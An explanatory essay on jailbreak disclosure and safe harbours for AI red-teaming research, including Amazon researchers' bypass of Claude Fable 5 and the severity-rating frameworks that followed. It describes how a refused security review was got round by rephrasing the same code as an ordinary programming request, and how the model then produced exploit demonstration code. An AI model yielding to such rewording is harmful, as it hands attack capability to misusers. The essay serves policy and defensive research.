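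### The dangers of publishing a jailbreak

When someone posts a working jailbreak on social media, attackers can use it to get harmful answers before the provider blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

Keeping a jailbreak secret is also risky. Other providers may have the same weakness, governments can't judge the threat, and a provider with no deadline may not act. Researchers who get no response may publish out of frustration or to force a repair. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

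Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. This suits complicated attacks like FAR.AI's, but it works less well when an attack is so simple that even a general description nearly reveals it, which was the difficulty with Claude Fable 5.

### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

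Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. A report of the work reached the US government. On 12 June, the day after Anthropic finished reversing the model's hidden limits on AI research, the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

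The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, and the requests stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive.

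Under coordinated disclosure, the provider would have received the details first and had time to respond. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter contained no specifics about the security concern and that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration and the report, so it had some information, but it had no chance to repair the flaw before the directive took effect.

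### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the report, according to the technology news site Techzine. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers made an ordinary programming request about the same code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

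Moussouris concludes that this "is not a guardrail bypass". Every day, defenders find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work, and she argues that a model that couldn't help with this would be worse at fixing bugs. She joined more than a hundred security leaders in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Her relevant experience includes helping to renegotiate international export controls on security software from 2013 to 2017. But Anthropic chose to show her the report. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, though an assessment from someone neither side had picked would still be better.

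Anthropic concedes there was a bypass but calls it minor. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the harmful ones, and it calls this extra caution a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon researchers got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities the classifiers are meant to block.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Kimi K2.7 has open weights, so export controls on Anthropic could not have kept attackers from using it.

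This is good evidence that the particular answers in the report were harmless. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted flaws. A test with only easy problems can't show whether the same wording would have helped someone find a difficult vulnerability that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose" the ability to find such vulnerabilities, which is a narrower claim than that it could not have.

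The exploit also doesn't fit comfortably into what Anthropic calls routine defensive work. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development in a high-risk category and says that automatic generation of exploits is blocked. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs, and Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit. These could easily be the same code, since a common way to test a repair is to attack the repaired code and check that the attack fails, so the classifiers have to handle code that is useful for both purposes.

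Much of the case for the government comes from Anthropic's own claims about its models. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger guardrails, and within days of its release researchers got it to do something it had refused to do. An official who didn't know what else the technique could get the model to do could reasonably have wanted to stop access while someone investigated.

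The form of the directive is harder to justify. It applied to foreign defenders as well as attackers, and did not itself restrict American criminals. Moussouris warned that it would harm defenders more than attackers, because Chinese and open-weight models were outside the controls. There are also signs that the dispute was about more than technical risk. Willison cites an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said a resolution might simply require a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". That is one unnamed source, but a researcher couldn't have predicted such a response from the severity of the flaw.

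Moussouris was partly right about the drawbacks of the fix. Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that it interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The speed of the fix supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's point that providers can block a known attack quickly. FAR.AI's July test, which found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, came after this fix.

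Publication did little damage in this case. News reports repeated the key request within days, but attackers couldn't use it because Fable 5 was offline. If the model had stayed online, the reports would have given every reader the technique about two weeks before Anthropic announced a fix.

### Did Amazon have permission?

There is no public confirmation that Anthropic authorised the tests. Anthropic describes the finding, thanks the researchers who worked with it afterwards and names Amazon as a Glasswing partner, but doesn't say whether it had approved an attempt to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

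The partnership makes some form of permission plausible. Moussouris says the researchers tested Mythos and Opus alongside Fable 5, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. But permission to use Mythos for defensive work doesn't automatically include permission to bypass the guardrails on a different product. The two companies may have had a private agreement that allowed this.

Whether the researchers needed permission depends partly on the same dispute. If Moussouris is right that they made an ordinary request and got an appropriate answer, they didn't bypass anything. If they did bypass a guardrail, they needed authorisation under Anthropic's usage policy, because they deliberately changed a request the model had refused. Anthropic treated the finding as a bypass and worked with Amazon to fix it, and there's no sign that it penalised anyone. An independent researcher with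 no partnership could not count on the same treatment.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. For software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System provides a shared severity score. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, an equivalent scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

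The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. It scores 0 if it works on only one vulnerability.
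- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It gets the full score if the technique is already public.

If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it works on everything and anyone can use it. A score of 4, the highest, means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.

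Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An attacker would have gained substantial capability if a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could. The same finding today would bring a gain of 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The sum sets a minimum severity level. An assessor can raise the level, for example if the provider has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but can't lower it. This limits a company's ability to play down an awkward finding after scoring it, though the company can still give it low initial scores, particularly for capability gain.

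A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted person keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is posted online. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, since fewer people can use a secret jailbreak. But the chemist could lower the rating of her own finding by handling it responsibly. If a provider used the rating to decide what to fix first, she might wait longer for a fix than someone who had published.

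### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum's members include Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which was not among the partners Anthropic named in July. Version 1.0 of the framework is open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

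The framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for that rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating even if it is popular or easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful, and that providers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

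Applying the framework to the Fable 5 finding shows where the two sides disagree. The table's final column assumes that the technique could release the model's full abilities, which is presumably what the government feared. The 1s and 2s are rough judgements.

| Component | What 0 means | What 3 means | On Anthropic's account | On the government's presumed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
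| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 2 |

Scope gets a 1 because the technique worked on several flaws but the kinds of help it produced were closely related. Deployment gets a 1 because the researchers needed several manual steps. Discovery gets a 2 because an ordinary programmer could have found the technique by accident, and the score would have risen to 3 once the press described the technique. Neither side has an obvious reason to dispute these three scores by much.

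The dispute is almost entirely about capability gain. The scores total 4 out of 12 on Anthropic's account and 7 on the other. The effective difference is larger than three points, because a capability gain of 0 also caps the final rating, so the other scores hardly matter. With a gain of 3, they do matter, and the floor would keep the clumsy technique from lowering the rating too far.

People could test that number by taking code with vulnerabilities that other available models can't find, trying the technique on Fable 5, and comparing its results with those of Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found few or none of the vulnerabilities, Anthropic's 0 would be much more convincing. If it did about as well as Mythos 5, the score would be close to 3. But an independent researcher has no access to Mythos 5, so she couldn't run this test and would have to rely on Anthropic, one of its partners or a government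 institute for the score that matters most.

### When providers write the scale

There are good reasons for providers to help design a severity scale. They know what their models can do without guardrails, they see unpublished attacks, and they have to respond to the ratings. A scale they had no part in designing might go unused. Even Techzine, which criticises Anthropic's role, thinks the factors are sensible to measure.

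Techzine objects that if governments adopted Anthropic's categories, competitors might have to build their safeguards around them, and large companies could gain lasting influence over their own regulation. OpenAI's absence in July made the draft look like one company's project. The Forum's version is less open to that criticism, although Tom's Hardware finds the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum. Chinese developers remain a problem for both schemes because nothing obliges them to use either one.

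A more immediate concern is that providers will also do much of the scoring. A company that advertises how well its model resists attacks has reason to find that a successful jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Gleave has reported flaws to several providers through FAR.AI, and he and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs. They suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include those decisions. This seems more useful than refining the scales further, because the Fable 5 scores would be just as disputed under a better-worded definition if Anthropic alone decided them.

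Measuring gain against existing tools also makes one company's weak guardrails reduce the apparent seriousness of failures at every other company. A jailbreak of a well-protected model scores lower if attackers can already get the same help from a badly protected one. That lower score is correct for an attacker choosing between the two models. But if several models failed together, each provider could point to the others and rate its own failure 0, even though fixing all of them would make attacks harder.

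Both schemes cover only cyberattacks, so neither could be used to rate the chemist's nerve-agent jailbreak. A provider that received her report would grade it by its own standards, and she would have no shared scale to cite if she disagreed.

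## Proposals to exempt good-faith research, and the objections

Since 2024, several groups have proposed a safe harbour for people who test guardrails, meaning a promise or legal rule that protects researchers from punishment if their work meets stated conditions. Whether providers should accept one depends on how good their reasons are for banning all testing without permission.

### The case for a general ban

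Longpre and colleagues, who made the best-known proposal, accept that providers wrote their bans to deter malicious users. They also concede that their argument needs "a more robust engagement with counterarguments". A provider could raise four serious objections.

One is that a provider can't see why someone is typing, so an exemption for anyone who professed good faith would exempt everyone.

But providers can't see intent when someone attacks their websites either, and there they accept an exemption. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to find and report technical flaws such as SQL injection, although a researcher's attempt can look just like a criminal's. Anthropic judges these people by their conduct, such as whether they report promptly, leave other people's data alone and stop once they have proved that the flaw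 exists. It excludes red teaming of its models from the same policy. Intent is equally hidden in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Hidden intent is a good reason to set conditions that a provider can check, but not to refuse an exemption altogether.

A provider could also argue that a general ban lets it act quickly, without proving harm. Suppose a user spends a day disguising a question about explosives in different ways and gets nothing useful. Under a general ban, the provider can close the account that day. If the terms forbade only harmful bypassing of the guardrails, the provider might have to wait until the user got a dangerous answer and then show that it was dangerous.

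The need to act quickly is a strong argument for letting providers suspend accounts on suspicion, but it doesn't justify keeping an account closed after its owner turns out to be a careful researcher. A provider can also stop a researcher immediately without having the power to sue her. Suspending first and reviewing afterwards would preserve that speed, although a team suspended by mistake could still lose weeks of work.

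The third argument is that permitted attacks would make malicious ones harder to find. Suppose a provider's systems flag 1,000 accounts a month for jailbreaking, and 50 of them belong to people who plan to do harm. Reviewers then find one dangerous account in every 20 they examine. If an exemption encouraged another 1,000 people a month to try jailbreaks, reviewers would find one in 40, and the dangerous accounts would stay open longer.

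Registration would remove most of this problem. If researchers gave the provider their account details in advance, reviewers could check a flagged account against the list in seconds. Monitoring might even improve, because researchers already attack models without permission and reviewers can't tell their traffic from anyone else's. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring among the aims of its jailbreak bounty, so it evidently thinks permitted attacks can help. The objection still holds against an exemption that requires no registration.

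A researcher who registers her accounts with the provider can't measure whether its account monitoring would catch her, because the provider already knows which accounts are hers. An independent body could instead hold her registration and confirm it only after the provider had flagged her.

The hardest objection to answer is that a successful test leaves the chemist with instructions for making a nerve agent, which someone could steal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbour protects only research that follows strict rules. That is a reasonable defence of looking for flaws, but it overlooks the risk from the model's answers. An adversary who would eventually have found the jailbreak could still get the instructions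 sooner by stealing them.

A researcher could reduce the danger by stopping after one answer, as Anthropic asks people who find software flaws to do. But one answer can't show that a jailbreak is universal. FAR.AI's standard required dozens of harmful answers in a single domain, so the tests that reveal most about a weapons guardrail also tend to produce the most dangerous material. This objection justifies strict rules on how researchers store and delete such answers, and perhaps a review before the work begins. But a general ban can also prohibit a study of whether a filter blocks innocent medical questions, and the objection doesn't apply to that kind of work.

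Any benefit of a ban also has to be weighed against its effect on honest people, who are the most likely to obey it. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers may avoid investigating the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. A ban still gives a provider grounds to remove malicious users it catches, but it can't stop those the provider hasn't noticed.

### Longpre and colleagues' two safe harbours

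The 2024 proposal would have providers make two promises: a legal safe harbour that protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one that protects their access. The promises are separate because a researcher can lose her account without being sued. Both would apply to research into any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, from weapons instructions to hate speech.

Under the legal safe harbour, a provider would promise not to threaten or sue a good-faith researcher who follows its disclosure policy. It would waive the terms that forbid her research, but only for that research. It would treat her work as authorised under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201 of copyright law. If someone else sued her, the provider would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

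The technical safe harbour is a weaker promise than the legal one. The provider would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise a researcher's account, and would restore any account it had penalised for good-faith research. It would agree not to restrict a study just because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer an independently reviewed access programme and a transparent way to appeal.

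In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them, respect other people's privacy and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law.

In the authors' view, the most important condition is that the provider must not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. A company just embarrassed by a jailbreak has an obvious reason to decide that the person who found it acted in bad faith. For the legal promise, a court would make the final decision, and the researcher would have to show that she had followed the rules.

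Courts are too slow to decide whether an account should stay open, so Longpre and colleagues suggest two alternatives. First, a provider could let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide in advance who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data. Second, a provider could allow appeals after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer.

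The paper's appendix sketches a system that combines registration with appeals. The chemist would register her name, access key, institution, research topics and timetable before she began. If the provider's systems later flagged her account, staff would look for her registration and could suspend her if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether she belonged to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged requests matched her stated plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. They could still suspend her if they were worried, but they would have to contact her supervisor or institution and explain why. She could then appeal and would be due a decision within, for example, 30 days.

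This system addresses many of the arguments for a ban, since the provider can still act immediately and can separate registered research from other traffic. It handles dangerous answers less well, because the researchers' duties are mostly those of software security and include no specific rules for storing or destroying weapons instructions that a model has written.

The proposal's legal safe harbour depends on a researcher's conduct, so in principle it is open to anyone. The technical safe harbour, as sketched, is much less useful to someone working alone because it depends on affiliation with a recognised institution.

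Neither promise protects researchers from prosecution, because a company can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberately generating certain content is a crime in some jurisdictions whatever the purpose, particularly with image and video models. The proposal doesn't cover a researcher's legal costs either. The abstract of the March 2024 draft used the phrase "indemnifying" research, which ordinarily means covering losses. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version published at a machine-learning conference, replaced the word with "protecting".

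### The open letter and the companies' responses

The authors released the draft with an open letter asking companies to adopt both protections. Digital Watch's *AI researchers call for access to generative AI systems to ensure safety* reports that the letter went to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney, and that it had more than 100 signatories. The total later passed 350. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) lists signatories including the journalist Julia Angwin, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who also co-wrote the paper.

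In January 2024, before the letter came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour for security research to include "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. The authors welcomed this but found the scope ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, and received no reply. OpenAI has since banned unsolicited safety testing, so it is unclear how much the extension still protects someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT.

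Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, was already more permissive. Its usage policy allowed intentional stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack. The policy did not include a promise not to sue, but it permitted the testing itself, which other companies forbade.

Anthropic opened its expanded jailbreak bounty five months after the letter. Stanford HAI lists this among the developments since the paper, but Anthropic linked the bounty to its White House commitments, and the timing doesn't show that the letter caused it. A bounty protects only its participants. Anthropic's disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, still makes its promise not to sue depend on good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of condition the letter most objected to. The policy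 also invites people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks in enough detail to reproduce them, so a researcher can report a jailbreak by an approved route after breaking Anthropic's rules to find it.

According to Stanford HAI, none of the seven companies in the original study offered comprehensive protection by February 2025. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies supported the idea but had cautious legal teams, and that several said they wouldn't change their policies until a government made them. The companies made these remarks privately to people campaigning for a law, so others can't check them, but they fit what the companies have done since.

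### HackerOne's version

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard promise covering good-faith AI research that any of its customers could adopt, modelled on one it had introduced for software security in 2022. Companies that adopt it can show a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so researchers can tell before they start that the promise applies. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

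HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must design their work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer. The words "unintended outcome" make this definition broader than the Justice Department's. A test of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group would probably qualify, although it has little to do with security.

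The statement also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, including withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product.

A company that adopts the statement makes three promises about qualifying research:

- It will exempt the research, on a limited basis, from any of its terms that would get in the way.
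- It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypasses technological protections.
- If someone else takes legal action against her, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith, if she asks and it has the information.

These promises cover much the same ground as Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbour, but HackerOne offers no equivalent of their technical safe harbour. Exempting research from the terms weakens a company's grounds for closing an account, but the company doesn't promise to keep the account open, restore it or hear an appeal. The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. That is better for researchers than a clause giving the company sole discretion, because a court could interpret the definition. But the company would still decide first, and few researchers could afford to challenge its decision.

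The promises apply only to systems the adopting company owns or controls, and only to research reported to it while its programme is active. The statement says it doesn't bind third parties, which matters because many companies build their products on someone else's model. Suppose a bank adopts the statement and runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude. If the chemist jailbreaks the chatbot and tells the bank, the bank has promised not to sue her. But the bank can't make that promise for Anthropic, whose usage policy also covers people who reach Claude through another company's app.

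No major model provider is known to have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, though the evidence is thin. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its launch announcement and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. A May 2026 record for a disclosure programme that Anthropic had closed shows that the programme carried HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research. The entry for the AI version is blank, which proves little because the programme was closed. Anthropic's current bounty for software flaws is more informative, because it excludes jailbreaks and Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith.

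CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research, and neither company answered its request for comment. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, and some of them do only five to ten hours a year. HackerOne's promise may still help people who test smaller companies' products, but there is no sign that it protects anyone who attacks ChatGPT or Claude directly.

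### A "Research Use" addendum

Davidson and colleagues want policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard addendum to providers' terms that explicitly permits genuine research, including on sensitive topics, "with appropriate ethical oversight". They base the idea on the academic licences that universities sign for commercial software and datasets.

An addendum is in one respect better than a promise not to sue, because it gives researchers permission. Under a safe harbour, they may still be breaking a rule that the provider has chosen not to enforce. The difference could matter to a university whose lawyers won't approve a project that breaches a contract, or to a journal that asks whether the authors followed the terms. A standard addendum would also save researchers from interpreting different clauses for each provider.

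But the proposal is only a few sentences long and omits most of the details it would need to work, including who counts as a researcher, who provides the oversight, and what happens if a provider suspends someone who has approval. Most provider terms let the company close accounts for several reasons, so a researcher with permission to jailbreak a model could still lose their account.

Ethical oversight is also poorly suited to guardrail testing. University ethics committees mainly protect study participants, and the chemist's study has none. A committee might decide that her project needs no review, or might approve it without input from anyone who can judge how dangerous the model's answers could be. If an addendum relied on such committees, they would need advice from weapons or security specialists for the riskiest work. With that advice, they could check how she plans to store and destroy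 what the model produces before she sends the first request, which neither safe harbour requires.

### Protection by statute

All three designs above need the provider's agreement, which the provider could usually withdraw later. Stanford HAI argues that if companies won't adopt safe harbours voluntarily, governments should require them to.

In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for research on social media platforms to generative AI. The safe harbour was part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill then before Congress, and probably didn't cover services such as OpenAI's API or Microsoft's Azure. They prefer this approach to relying only on an exemption from section 1201, because with that exemption alone researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

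They also drafted an amendment that would use the government's power as a customer. The Defense Department already had to create a bounty programme for security flaws in the AI models it was adopting. The amendment would extend the programme to cover unsafe behaviour and require the department's contracts to allow people to take part. A provider that wanted the department's business would then have to accept some outside testing. The amendment would not protect people who tested a chatbot outside the programme.

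A European Union law already requires large social media platforms to give researchers some access and protection. Davidson and colleagues think it is unclear whether that law or its British counterpart covers language models, so researchers can't rely on either.

Unlike a company's promise, a statute could bind every provider in the country, including those that ignore open letters, and protect researchers from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues note that a prosecutors' policy, like the Justice Department's, could provide that protection more quickly, but only legislation could guarantee it.

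Legislation is slow, applies only in the jurisdiction that passes it, and fixes a definition of good faith that, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, may have to change as models create new risks. A rule on account access would be the hardest part to write. Barring a provider from suing the chemist would burden the provider little, but requiring it to keep answering her questions about nerve agents while it investigates her would be much harder to defend. A sensible statute would probably guarantee a prompt appeal and let the provider suspend her in the meantime.

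### Two researchers under the four designs

Suppose a university team sends 20,000 automated attacks to a provider's API over a week. The team uses an account in the university's name, keeps harmful answers on a secure computer and reports what it finds. Suppose also that an unaffiliated hobbyist discovers a jailbreak and posts the working prompt online that evening. The table assumes that the provider has adopted each design or that the law is in force.

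| Design | University team | Hobbyist who posts at once | What could still happen to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' two safe harbours | Protected from a lawsuit by the provider; account has some protection if the team registered | Not protected | Temporary suspension, prosecution, claims by third parties |
| HackerOne's safe harbour | Protected from being sued or reported by the provider | Not protected | Suspension, prosecution, claims by other companies |
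| "Research Use" addendum | Has permission under the contract, if it gets ethical approval | Not protected | Suspension, prosecution, claims by third parties |
| Statute | Protected from every provider the law covers, and from prosecution if the law says so | Probably not protected | Suspension, unless the law limits it; claims under foreign law |

The team does reasonably well under all four proposals, mainly because it can show what it planned and what it did. Automating the attacks shouldn't count against it. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, 20,000 attacks in a week are less than 0.03% of the traffic, so the provider would struggle to argue that they disrupted anything. The greater risk is to the team's account, since that many attacks would almost certainly trigger an automated flag. Only Longpre and colleagues' design specifies what the provider should do next.

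That protection may have drawbacks. If the university controlled the access keys, it would be responsible for any misuse, and its lawyers might forbid experiments that the provider would have tolerated.

The hobbyist loses protection because he published before telling anyone. He should lose it if the jailbreak produces weapons instructions, but the result would be much the same if his prompt only made a chatbot swear. HackerOne's harm test might treat the two cases differently, but he would still have to report the prompt to qualify. Longpre and colleagues would have him report it promptly and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. A less rigid rule would set the waiting period according to the harm a jailbreak could do, which would require a severity scale that covers more than cyberattacks.

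Suppose a researcher reports a weapons jailbreak, receives only an automated reply and posts the full prompt after 90 days. If 90 days was the agreed period and publication broke no law, he would have a good claim to the legal safe harbour, even if the prompt still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule would suit this case better, because after 90 days he could announce the flaw and the provider's silence but would have to keep the prompt confidential.

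Even if he does everything right, his account has less protection than the team's. The addendum would probably exclude him because he has no ethics committee, and the technical safe harbour because he has no recognised institution. Longpre and colleagues suggest that nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community, could be among the bodies that authorise researchers. Such a group could vouch for him, but it would then be responsible for what he did with its keys, so it would have good reason to turn away someone it doesn't know.
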